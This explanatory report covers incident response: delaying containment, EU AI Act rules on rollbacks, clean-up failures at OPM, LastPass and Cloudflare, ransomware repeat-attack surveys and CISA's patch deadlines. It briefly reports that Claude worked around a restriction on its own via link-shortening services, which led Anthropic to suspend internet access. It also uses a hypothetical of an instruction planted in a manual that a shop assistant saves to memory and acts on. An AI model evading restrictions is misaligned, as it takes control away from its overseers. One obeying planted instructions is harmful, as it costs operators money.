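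The suspension of internet access has no set end date and will last until Anthropic confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company says that the new tools blocked every case in its report, but it has not treated that result as sufficient. Anthropic could be this cautious because few people outside the company depend on its internal tests. The same suspension would have been more disruptive for an operator whose customers needed web access. Anthropic's suspension doesn't cover customers who connect Claude to a browser. To address the underlying behaviour, Anthropic is changing how it trains its models.

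Slow detection was also the main problem in another Anthropic incident. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model, and then used models for work outside their assignments. The access stayed open for several weeks. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Better monitoring might have shortened the access by weeks, far more than a faster response to the tip could have.

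### When to wait

An intruder, unlike a sycophantic model, can react to being noticed. Suppose the furniture shop locks the supplier's account on Monday morning, not knowing that the intruder also has an administrator's password. This closes the only entrance the shop could watch and alerts the intruder, who may start using the other password, delete logs or stay quiet for a month.

Acting too early is a standard worry in incident response. In 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint advisory on common mistakes by responders. It warns against resetting passwords and blocking an attacker's servers too early, because the attacker probably has other passwords and can move to servers the defenders do not know about.

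NIST's 2012 guide, since replaced, acknowledged that some organisations delay containment to collect more evidence. They move the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can watch the attacker's activity. The guide said responders should discuss this strategy with their legal department first and should not monitor an attacker in any other way. It also said delaying containment is dangerous because the attacker could gain further access or break into other systems. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may be liable if the attacker uses its system against somebody else.

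Those warnings are even more serious for an AI agent that can pay out money or operate machinery, because it may do a lot of damage before the person watching can react. However, stopping the harm and removing the intruder are separate steps, and the argument for delay is mostly about removing the intruder. The shop can cut off refunds immediately, then leave the supplier's account open for a day, send anything uploaded there to a folder the assistant never reads, and watch where else the intruder tries to log in.

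The intruder may still notice that refunds have stopped, so this plan gives up some secrecy. That seems justified, since the shop was paying out six times its normal refunds. Waiting would make more sense if the intruder had only been reading product manuals. Even then, the shop should decide beforehand how long to watch and what would make it stop watching. If nobody is available to watch continuously, the delay just gives the intruder more time.

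### Whether an emergency rollback can break EU law

Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act adds a legal reason to protect evidence. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before it performs "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes (text from Springlex).

On that wording, an emergency rollback is probably lawful, because the rule restricts investigations and the purpose of the rollback is to stop harm. It would also be odd if Article 73 prohibited a step that Article 20, once it applies, may require immediately.

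Containment and investigation can overlap. A rollback also helps identify the cause, because if the harm stops, the latest update was probably responsible. A provider that tries five versions in turn to see which ones fail is clearly investigating, even if it describes the work as an emergency response.

Two precautions would remove most of the risk. The provider can keep a complete copy of the faulty version with its settings and logs, so that the rollback doesn't limit later investigation of the causes. It can also send the authority a short message before rolling back. Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities, but not to wait for their permission. A provider that overwrites its only copy of the faulty model without telling anyone is in a much weaker position.

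The European Commission's draft guidance seems somewhat stricter than the Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), it prohibits changing the system during the investigation without informing the authorities, if the changes could affect later analysis. That could cover a rollback made for any reason during an investigation, and the summary mentions no exception for emergencies. The final guidance may settle the question before Article 73 applies.

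Once the article applies, a provider can usually protect itself by first blocking users from the system, which stops the harm without altering the model. It then copies the evidence, messages the authority and rolls back, in that order. For a system like the emergency-call program, where blocking access could itself endanger callers, the provider may have to roll back within minutes and message the authority at the same time. Latham & Watkins put the fines for breaking the reporting rules at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A cautious legal department might delay an urgent rollback for fear of such a fine. The final guidance could prevent this by stating that a provider may contain the harm first if it keeps a copy and reports the change promptly.

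## Checking that the cause is gone: what repeat cyberattacks show

Once an operator has stopped the harm and saved the evidence, it has to remove the cause and check that none of it remains. AI incidents offer little guidance on how often that check fails, but cyberattacks offer more because organisations have been removing intruders for decades and a few have published detailed accounts of what they missed.

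### How an intruder survives a clean-up

Suppose the person who planted the furniture shop's sofa manual had also broken into the shop's network. Even after the staff delete the manual and lock the supplier's account, the intruder could still have several ways back into the network.

The simplest way back in is a stolen credential. A password or API key works for anyone who has it until somebody changes it. A session token, which tells a website that a user has already logged in, keeps working on some systems even after the user changes the password. Staff therefore list every password, key and token the intruder could have reached, replace them all and end every open session. They then watch the logs for anyone trying the old ones.

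An intruder with administrator's rights can also create a hidden account with an ordinary-looking name. Defenders can check for one by comparing all the accounts and their permissions with a list of the people and programs that should have them. After attackers broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) advised Okta's customers to look for new users, reactivated users and changed permissions.

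A second foothold is malware or a backdoor on another machine. In a survey for Barracuda's *The Ransomware Insights Report 2025*, 21% of ransomware victims (whose data is locked until they pay) said their attackers had installed a backdoor or something similar. Forensic triage, a quick examination for signs of an intruder, can find one, but only if it covers every device. SANS, a security training organisation, describes attackers who launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam.

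Backups made after the intruder arrived can bring the malware back. Staff need to work out the date of the first entry, choose an older copy and examine it on an isolated machine before restoring it. In Cybereason's *Ransomware* (2024), 56% of respondents said their organisation took between three and 12 months to detect a breach, so last month's backup would often be too recent.

Finally, the original entry route may still be open to the same intruder or another one. To check, responders find out how the intruder got in, close that route and repeat the attack to confirm that it fails. Closing the route does not remove anyone already inside, a warning the US cybersecurity agency CISA gives about patches.

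Organisations should clean and rebuild their systems before resetting passwords, according to CISA's ransomware guide as summarised in TechInformed's *Critical vulnerabilities remain visible after ransomware disclosures, report finds*. If malware is still recording what staff type, the intruder will get their new passwords too.

### The Office of Personnel Management, 2014

In 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the files from background checks on people who needed security clearances. That March a third party alerted it to an intruder in its network. Officials believed the intruder was confined to an area without personnel data, and they decided to watch the intruder, according to *The OPM hack explained*. While they watched, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background-check files, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key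 Events* (2016).

On 7 May a second intruder logged in with a contractor's credentials, installed malware and created a backdoor, all without OPM noticing. On 27 May the first intruder began installing keystroke-recording software on database administrators' computers, and OPM carried out a mass eviction that it called the "Big Bang". OPM was confident at the time that this had removed the first intruder's foothold (Krebs on Security, 2016), but the second intruder's backdoor survived.

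The intruders began stealing background files on 3 July, according to The Cipher Brief. ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study OPM* reports that thefts of clearance files, personnel files and fingerprints continued until March 2015. OPM discovered the breach only that April, almost 11 months after the eviction. The intruders took data on 22 million people.

None of these accounts mentions a deadline. OPM did have to act in some haste because the first intruder was getting closer to the clearance files, but more time would probably not have helped. OPM had already watched the first intruder for 20 days after the second one arrived. Its main problem was that it didn't know about the second intruder, so it planned the eviction around the first. Watching was also risky, because the copied documents could help an attacker find the clearance files.

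The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) also attributes the breach to older failures, including the leadership's neglect of repeated security recommendations from OPM's inspector general. Democrats on the committee published a rebuttal about who was to blame, according to CyberScoop.

### LastPass, 2022

LastPass, which stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, carried out a much longer clean-up and still missed something. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, reconstructed the events in its *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025).

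On 11 August 2022 an automatic alert showed that someone was misusing a LastPass software developer's account. The company started a formal investigation the next day and hired the security firm Mandiant the day after that. The intruder had copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code. LastPass took away the developer's laptop, spent six weeks destroying and rebuilding the affected system, and replaced the passwords and keys that the intruder could have read.

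One of the stolen keys protected the backups of customers' data. LastPass thought this key was safe because it was encrypted and only four senior engineers had the means to decrypt it, which they kept in their own LastPass vaults. But on 12 August, a day after the alert, an attacker had broken into the home computer of one of those engineers through a known flaw in Plex, a program for streaming films and music. The attacker recorded the engineer's master password.

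The attacker also needed a cloud storage key to reach the backups. LastPass replaced its storage keys between 16 and 18 August, but on 20 August the attacker exported the contents of the engineer's vault, which included what was needed to open the backups. The attacker continued copying data until 22 September. A week before that, LastPass's chief executive told customers there was no evidence that the August incident had involved any access to their data.

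Amazon's monitoring service raised further alerts in October. LastPass forwarded the first to a mailing list that consisted almost entirely of a sister company's staff, and its own security team heard nothing for 18 days. LastPass (2023) later told customers that it had declared the first incident closed before learning that the attacker had used information from it to start the second. (The ICO has no proof that the same attacker was behind both.)

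LastPass's six-week rebuild with outside experts does not seem rushed. The company still did not know how the intruder had compromised the laptop, or everything the intruder had done, when it closed the incident, because the intruder had covered some tracks and a scheduled operating system upgrade happened at the same time. But keeping the incident open for longer would not have saved the backups, since the attacker was copying them during the rebuild. LastPass probably would have saved them by acting faster, replacing the encrypted key in the first week and re-encrypting the backups with the new one.

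The ICO fined LastPass about £1.2 million. Its findings were about company rules that let senior staff open work vaults on personal devices and link those vaults to personal accounts, not about the speed of the clean-up.

### Cloudflare, 2023

Cloudflare, which speeds up and protects other companies' websites, was one of the Okta customers that the attackers reached. It discovered them on 18 October 2023. That week, Zaman and colleagues wrote that the response team had identified the full scope of the compromise and contained it before the attackers could establish a lasting presence.

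The attackers obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials through Okta. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, the company meant to replace them all but left out one token and three accounts because staff wrongly believed they were unused.

An intruder started trying the leftover credentials on 14 November and reached Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug database the next day. Some of the records the intruder opened there were about the response to the Okta incident. On 16 November the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if the stolen one stopped working. On 22 November the intruder installed Sliver, a tool for controlling a computer remotely.

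Cloudflare's security team received an alert at 16:00 on 23 November. It disabled the stolen account 35 minutes later, and 48 minutes after that it found a fake account the intruder had created. Sliver, a remote-control tool the intruder had installed, was still running. The intruder remained active until 10:44 the next morning, more than 18 hours after losing the first account, and the team removed Sliver at 11:59. If the team had stopped after disabling the stolen account, the intruder could still have returned through the fake account or Sliver.

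Haste may have contributed to the mistake in October, given how soon Cloudflare announced success. But the company had almost four weeks to correct the mistake before anyone exploited it, and it mentions no deadline in its account. The false belief that the four credentials were unused was also a poor reason to keep them, since cancelling an unused credential disrupts nothing.

Cloudflare's second clean-up relied much less on what the staff believed. They replaced every production credential (more than 5,000), examined 4,893 systems for signs of the intruder, and wiped and reinstalled every machine in the global network. They also sent equipment from a data centre in São Paulo back to its manufacturers, although the intruder had failed to get into it. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare still replaced the equipment. The security firm CrowdStrike, which investigated separately,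 found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

The main effort lasted until 5 January, but customers' services kept running throughout, so Cloudflare could contain the intruder within a day and still spend six weeks on the checks. A smaller company might not be able to afford the staff or the hardware.

### What the surveys of repeat attacks measure

These organisations published their mistakes, or had them exposed, because the incidents were serious, so the cases can't show how often clean-ups fail. Security companies have produced figures that seem to show this, but they also sell products that such figures make more attractive. Besides Barracuda and Cybereason, these companies include Proofpoint (2026), Black Kite (*2026 Ransomware Report*, 2026) and Sophos (*The State of Ransomware 2026*, 2026).

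| Who commissioned it | Sample | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barracuda; Vanson Bourne ran the survey | 2,000 security decision-makers in April and May 2025, of whom 1,146 reported a successful ransomware attack | Number of successful attacks in the past 12 months | 31% of victims suffered two or more |
| Cybereason; Censuswide ran the survey | 1,008 security professionals in September and October 2023, all from organisations with a breach in the previous 24 months | Whether organisations that paid a ransom suffered another attack | 78% of payers did: 36% from the same attacker and 42% from a different one |
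| Proofpoint | 953 security professionals in 12 countries, in March and April 2026 | Whether organisations that paid a ransom faced another demand | 37% of payers did |
| Black Kite, from its own scans | 7,551 organisations that ransomware gangs listed as victims between April 2025 and March 2026 | Weaknesses visible from the internet in the latest scan | 43.5% had a critical unpatched flaw; 30.8% had a flaw that attackers are known to exploit |
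| Sophos; Vanson Bourne ran the survey | 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations suffered an attack in the past year, from January to March 2026 | Time taken to "fully recover" | 16% took less than a day, 55% a week or less, 83% a month or less |

Chance alone could produce a figure as high as Barracuda's 31%, which the company takes as a sign that victims do not fully investigate and close their security gaps. In its survey, 57% of organisations suffered at least one successful attack during the year and 43% suffered none. If attacks happen at random, and an earlier attack makes a later one no more likely, the chance of suffering none is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of attacks per organisation. Setting this equal to 0.43 gives λ ≈ 0.84.

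The chance of exactly one attack is λe^(−λ), or about 0.36, which leaves 0.21 for two or more. Dividing that by the 0.57 chance of at least one attack gives about 36%. So even if every victim had cleaned up perfectly, more than a third might have suffered a second attack within the year. Real attacks are not random, since some organisations are easier targets and others improve their defences after an attack. The calculation shows that the 31% is no evidence that the clean-ups failed, but it doesn't show that they worked.

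Cybereason's 36% comes closer to measuring recurrence, because it counts payers hit again by the same attacker. But that attacker could have returned with a new phishing email even after a perfect clean-up. Other attackers hit a further 42% of payers, and may have used the same weakness or a different one.

Cybereason's sample may also be unrepresentative of victims in general. In it, 84% of organisations paid, whereas Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes payment rates as being at record lows. However, Coveware's article is more recent and draws on a different selection of cases, because the company helps victims respond to extortion. Cybereason's own figures are also hard to reconcile. If 84% paid and 78% of those suffered another attack, then at least 66% of the whole sample suffered more than one, but Cybereason's announcement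 (2024) put the share with more than one ransomware attack in 24 months at 56%. Some of the repeat attacks may have fallen outside that period, but the company does not explain the difference.

Cybereason gives no repeat rate for organisations that refused to pay, so its 78% figure among those that paid cannot show that paying leads to further attacks. Barracuda found that 37% of victims attacked two or more times had paid, compared with 29% of those attacked once. It suggests that criminals return to organisations known to pay. Poor security could also explain the difference, if it both attracts repeated attacks and leaves victims without usable backups, so that they have to pay.

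Proofpoint counted second demands, which do not require a second intrusion. Paubox (2026), a healthcare email company, describes how Change Healthcare paid one gang after a data theft in 2024, then paid the gang's partner, which still had the same data. Cleaning up Change Healthcare's network could not have prevented the second demand. The rate also varies by country, with 22% in the UK, according to ITPro's *Companies are still paying ransoms to cyber criminals despite official advice*, and 48% in India.

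Black Kite scanned victims' systems from outside instead of surveying victims, so its results don't depend on respondents' memories, but they can't show whether a remaining flaw was the one the attackers used. Cybersecurity Dive reported the results as weaknesses that persist even after victims complete their incident response. However, in Black Kite's *2026 Mid-Market Ransomware Report* (2026), 28.3% of 120,128 monitored companies had a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, only slightly below the 30.8% among victims. This comparison is rough because the two groups may differ in size and industry, but it suggests that victims end up with about the same security as other companies.

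Some of Black Kite's measures improved after the attacks. Its score for botnet activity, a sign that criminals control some of an organisation's computers, fell from 9.7 to 3.1. But its measure of stolen passwords in criminals' collections rose by 175%. This pattern would fit clean-ups that removed malware but left passwords exposed, although averages across thousands of organisations cannot confirm that this happened at any one of them.

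None of these figures isolates the effect of a fast recovery. Sophos measured recovery times but published nothing on repeat attacks, while Barracuda and Cybereason counted repeat attacks but did not relate them to recovery times. Vanson Bourne ran the surveys for Barracuda and Sophos, so asking about both recovery times and repeat attacks in one survey should be easy.

A severe intrusion takes longer to repair and is probably harder to remove completely, so slow recoveries might be followed by more repeat attacks even if taking longer helped prevent them. A fair test would compare similar intrusions with faster and slower recoveries, and would record whether the second attacker used something left over from the first. The test could not rely on victims' own confidence. In a survey by Veeam, a company that sells backup software, nine in ten security leaders believed they could recover quickly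 from ransomware, but only 28% managed to restore all their data, according to ITPro's *Security leaders overconfident about ransomware recovery*.

### From intruders to AI faults

Most of the lessons about intruders apply directly when someone has attacked an AI system. The furniture shop's assistant has credentials for the payment system, which the intruder may have copied. The assistant may also have saved an instruction from the sofa manual in its memory, where it would remain after the manual was deleted and act as a second foothold. An old copy of the search index may be an infected backup, and the supplier's upload page is the entry route. If the shop followed the example of Cloudflare's second clean-up, it would replace every key the assistant could use, including any that appear untouched in the logs.

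Repeat rates in surveys of ransomware victims are no guide to how often an accidental AI fault will return. Ransomware gangs come back because there is money in it. When OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, there was no attacker behind the fault to look for another way into ChatGPT or wait for the staff to relax.

The difference also affects how much an operator can learn from a quiet period. Cloudflare's leftover credentials went unused for 27 days, so two quiet weeks of monitoring would have been falsely reassuring. Two weeks of ordinary conversations with a repaired chatbot are better evidence, provided they include the kinds of request that caused the failure. An operator may therefore be justified in restarting a system sooner after an accidental fault than after an intrusion.

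Some AI incidents fall between the two. Users who try to make a chatbot misbehave can reword their requests after each repair, even though they never break into anything. An agent can also work around a restriction on its own, as Claude did with link-shortening services. In both cases the failure can recur in a different way, so repeating the original request isn't enough to check that the cause is gone.

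The operator often won't know at first which kind of incident it has. The weekend's refunds could have looked to the shop's staff like a glitch, a bookkeeping error or an attack. Until they rule out an attack, they have good reason to replace the credentials and search for other footholds, even if the assistant seems to be working normally again.

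## Patching by a fixed date: results of the US federal deadlines

Few AI rules set deadlines for repairs, but the US government has set deadlines for its own agencies to repair software for years. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sets them in binding operational directives (BODs), which civilian agencies must follow. These are probably the best-documented repair deadlines, and they cover a fairly easy case. Somebody has already identified the flaw, and the vendor has usually published a patch, so the agency only has to install it in time.

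### From 30 days to three

BOD 19-02, issued in April 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity flaws in systems that anyone could reach from the internet. Severity was based on a standard score for how much damage a flaw could do, regardless of whether anyone was exploiting it.

In November 2021, BOD 22-01 began basing patch deadlines on whether attackers were already using a flaw. CISA started a public list of such flaws, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. Agencies had 14 days to fix recent flaws on the list and six months to fix older ones, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). They also had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

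CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced both directives on 10 June 2026. It gives agencies three, 14 or 60 days to patch, or lets them wait until the next major upgrade. The directive justifies the shorter limits by warning that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" once a patch is out. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and AI can help them turn that knowledge into a working attack. Heaton's *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (2026) cites figures from the security company Checkmarx showing that the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to its first use by attackers fell from 840 days in 2018 to under two days now.

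### Four questions that set the date

Under BOD 26-04 the deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines:

- Can outsiders reach the vulnerable system over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list?
- Can attackers reliably automate an attack, from finding a target to breaking in?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or all the information on the system? Anything less counts as partial control.

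| Reachable from outside? | Attack automatable? | Control gained | Deadline if on CISA's list | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage | 60 days |
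| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | Next upgrade |

Three or more answers on the dangerous side always mean three days. The agency must add forensic triage when those answers include both a place on the list and total control. (Tenable describes triage as necessary for every listed flaw that gives total control, but the table makes an exception for internal systems where attackers cannot automate the attack.)

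A recent flaw in Cisco Expressway shows how the table works. Expressway is a gateway that lets people outside an office join its Cisco video calls. Built-in credentials let an attacker who could reach certain gateways over the network run any command on them without logging in. Cisco released a fix on 21 October 2026. CISA listed the flaw on 20 November, with a deadline of 23 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA Gives Agencies Three Days to Shut the Cisco Expressway Hole* (2026).

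A gateway facing the internet is open to outside access, and its vulnerability is on the list and gives attackers total control. The agency therefore has three days to patch it and must do triage, whether or not attackers can automate the attack. For an internal gateway, the agency has three days if attackers can automate the attack and 14 if they can't. CISA's own entry set a single date and asked for triage.

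Giving internal systems more time carries some risk. CISA puts exposed systems first because intruders already inside a network mostly move around without exploiting software flaws, as Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* explains. That may be true in general, but in one intrusion that ThreatRoundup describes, attackers took over two internet-facing gateways and then exploited flaws to reach two internal ones. Securin's *SSVC just got teeth* also objects that the table rates each flaw separately, while attackers combine them. Two flaws that can each wait may together open a route from the internet to the centre of a network.

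Agencies may also lack the answers they need. CISA's directive promises ratings for every catalogued flaw on every question except outside access, which depends on the agency's own network. But Garrity reports in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that only 45.8% of flaws had ratings for automation and control when the directive came out. Garrity's company, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, simply tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't (FedRAMP, 2026).

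### Why the shortest deadline adds a search for intruders

CISA added triage because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, according to the announcement reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction*.

A 2024 break-in at a federal agency, described in lessons CISA later published from its response, shows why the check matters. On 11 July, attackers used a flaw in GeoServer, a mapping program, to enter one of the agency's servers. CISA added the flaw to its list four days later. On 24 July, while the agency was still within its patching deadline, the attackers used the same flaw to enter a second server. A three-day deadline would have expired on 18 July and could have protected the second server, but not the first. The agency had to detect the intruder on the first server before it could respond.

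For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance recommends a timetable measured in hours from when CISA adds the flaw to its list. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarises the timetable.

| Hours after listing | What the agency should do |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires triage, call in the response team, set the limits of the search, and arrange communications that don't depend on systems an intruder may control |
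| 2–24 | Save the evidence, starting with anything in memory that a shutdown would erase, then install critical patches |
| 6–24 | Begin containing the affected systems, without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder too soon |
| 24–48 | Begin analysing the evidence for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, hidden ways back in and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Produce a report on what happened, what the agency did and what it should do next |

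Commentators disagree about whether triage comes before or after patching. Delinea, a security vendor, tells customers that agencies must complete triage first. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* also reports that triage comes first, but IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls it "post-remediation".

The confusion probably comes from CISA's wording. Its bulletin (CISA, 2026) tells agencies to check whether an adversary compromised the system "before the patch was applied". That phrase could refer to when the check happens, but it makes more sense if it refers to when the break-in happened. The timetable confirms this, because the agency collects the evidence, installs the patch, and then analyses what it collected. The advice to organisations in *2023 Top Routinely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (CISA,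 FBI and NSA, 2024) to look for signs of compromise before patching fits this order fairly well.

This order reduces the conflict between speed and thoroughness, because collecting evidence takes much less time than understanding it. But an agency that follows the timetable will often run a patched system for a day or more before it knows whether an intruder is inside. The timetable also ends with a report and recommended next steps rather than the intruder's removal, so an agency could meet every deadline and still have an intruder in its network.

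Three days of triage also cannot rule out an intruder. IANS Research expects most agencies to search for known traces of an attack, such as file names or addresses that other victims have reported. Such a search can miss an attacker who uses new tools.

### Whether the deadlines sped up patching

Indirect evidence suggests that BOD 22-01 worked. A 2024 study of CISA's list by Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix listed flaws, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's dates.

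Neither comparison isolates the effect of a deadline. Attackers were already using the listed flaws, so many organisations would have fixed them sooner even if CISA had set no dates. Agencies differ from private companies in other ways, including the regular scans CISA runs on their systems. Still, the deadlines seem to have had some effect, even without penalties.

According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that CISA officials cited this drop when they defended the new directive. Heaton adds that the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. These figures cover organisations in general, most of which do not have to meet CISA's deadlines, so they do not show that BOD 22-01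 failed in the agencies it bound.

Organisations may be falling behind because the number of flaws is growing faster than their capacity to fix them, and a shorter deadline does not add capacity. The security company Qualys studied more than a billion repair records from 10,000 organisations and found that they were closing about 400 million more cases a year than before. Yet the share of critical flaws still open after seven days had risen from 56% to 63%, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions.

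BOD 26-04 is meant to make room for urgent patches by postponing less urgent ones. Before issuing the directive, CISA tested its table on one large agency's flaws. About 1% of the flaws required a patch within three days, and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. This approach could plausibly speed up urgent patches without overloading staff, but the test covered only one agency and measured workload rather than results.

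### Agencies on the eve of the compliance date

Agencies must meet the new timelines from 7 December 2026. As of 5 December there seem to be no published figures on how many are ready. When CISA issued the directive, The Record questioned whether agencies short of money and expertise could patch so quickly. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, conceded that triage would be new to some agencies and offered CISA's help with the analysis.

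Agencies have had practice with three-day deadlines, because CISA began setting them months before the timelines became compulsory. In August it gave agencies three days to fix some old flaws and two weeks for another that attackers could exploit only if they already had access to the machine, according to ComplianceHub.wiki. The old severity score no longer determines the deadline. One of the flaws due on 23 November scored only 6.5 out of 10 (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*).

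Three-day deadlines have also become common. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, at least 12 of the flaws that CISA listed between 25 November and 4 December had three-day deadlines, and four had 14-day ones. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, had predicted that short deadlines would be frequent. CISA's figure of 1% may still be right, since it covers every flaw in an agency's systems, while the list contains only the flaws that attackers use. But the staff who deal with new listings now usually face a three-day deadline.

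DePinto and Wang write in *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* that the three days are calendar days. CISA listed at least five of those flaws on Wednesday 25 November, the day before Thanksgiving, and set a Saturday deadline for fixing them. Attackers also work through public holidays, but an agency with only its holiday staff on duty will find it harder to test a patch or examine a server properly.

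FedRAMP's new rules for cloud companies that serve the government also take effect on 7 December, but a company with a corrective plan can keep its certification until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it. The threat of revocation gives companies a much stronger incentive to comply than BOD 22-01 gave agencies, but also a stronger incentive to report unfinished repairs as complete.

Agencies can wrongly report success without intending to. In September 2025 an emergency directive gave agencies about a day to update certain Cisco firewalls that attackers were exploiting. TechRadar's *CISA warns exploited Cisco flaws are a serious risk, so patch now* reports that CISA later warned that some agencies had failed to patch them properly. Some devices that agencies had marked as patched were running a version that was still vulnerable. The short deadline may have contributed, though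 staff can pick the wrong version without any time pressure. CISA caught the mistake because it checked the version numbers instead of relying on agencies' descriptions of devices as "patched".

### The risk of a bad patch

Installing a patch quickly is also risky, because the patch may be faulty. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), by Beattie, Arnold, Cowan and colleagues, is the classic treatment of this problem. As a patch gets older, the risk of installing it falls, because other users discover its faults and the vendor corrects them. Meanwhile, the risk of leaving the system unpatched rises, because more attackers learn to exploit the vulnerability it fixes.

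In simplified form, let b(t) be the chance that a patch still proves faulty when an organisation installs it t days after release, and a(t) the chance that attackers have broken in by then. If a faulty patch costs B and a break-in costs A, the organisation should patch when the two expected costs meet:

b(t) × B = a(t) × A

Beattie and colleagues used records of patches that vendors had withdrawn or revised to identify two good times to patch, 10 and 30 days after release. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because attackers have become much faster since 2002, which shortens the time before waiting becomes riskier than patching.

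In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), Li and Paxson examined thousands of security fixes in open-source software and found that nearly 5% harmed the software in some way and about 7% failed to close the hole completely. In the first half of 2022, Google's Project Zero counted 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before a patch existed. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and more thorough patches could have prevented many of them.

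To see roughly what these rates imply, suppose 5% of patches cause an outage, waiting ten days would reveal half of the bad ones, and a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage. Waiting then avoids a 2.5% chance of an outage, which is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during those ten days is below 0.25%. For an exposed system with a flaw that attackers are already using, the chance is probably higher, so prompt patching makes sense. If an outage would do as much harm as a break-in, as it might for software that ranks emergency calls, the threshold rises to 2.5% and the decision is much less clear.

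Some three-day deadlines are also less hasty than they sound, because CISA counts from when it lists a flaw, not from when the vendor releases the patch. The Expressway patch was 30 days old when CISA listed the flaw. Rojas (2026), in *CISA sets November 10 deadline for high-severity Node.js flaw*, reports that the patch for a recent flaw in Node.js, a program that runs many websites, came out on 21 October and that agencies had until 10 November to install it. By the deadlines, other users had probably found most of the serious faults in both patches.

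The danger is greatest when attacks begin as soon as the patch appears. In December 2021 attackers started exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used in a huge number of programs. The first widely used patch was incomplete, a second followed about three days later, and a third within days of that. An organisation that closed the case after the first patch would still have been vulnerable. Waiting for the third would have been worse, because attacks on the original flaw were already widespread, so the sensible course was to install the first patch quickly and keep the case open.

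### Too fast and too slow

Critics of the three-day limit mostly worry about testing. In a column for SC Media, Brad LaPorte, chief marketing officer of the security company Morphisec, argues that government systems mix old software with custom programs and need careful testing before any change. He says skipping those tests leads to outages that spread from one system to another. The column includes no figures on how often this happens, but the fear is reasonable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It was a routine update to the software's detection rules, not an urgent patch, but it shows how far the effects of an untested change can spread.

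LaPorte also claims that the rule turns every severe flaw into an emergency, which CISA's test contradicts. The law firm Wiley Rein is more careful in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), which calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the directive doesn't address flaws that have no patch. CISA does tell agencies to contact it if they have severe difficulty installing a patch. Beardsley also doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch at this pace.

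CISA replied that it had chosen three days because agencies could meet that deadline. "That is why we didn't choose, for example, a 24-hour deadline," Butera told reporters, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. CISA had discussed the new deadlines with some agencies beforehand, and it gave all of them 180 days to prepare.

Others think three days is too long. Action1's *CISA BOD 26-04* reports that attackers used 28.3% of flaws with publicly available attack code within 24 hours of disclosure. LaPorte makes the same complaint and says an AI agent could find a flaw and attack within hours. Both companies sell products that promise faster protection, but the problem is real because no patching deadline that people can meet will stop an attack on the first day.

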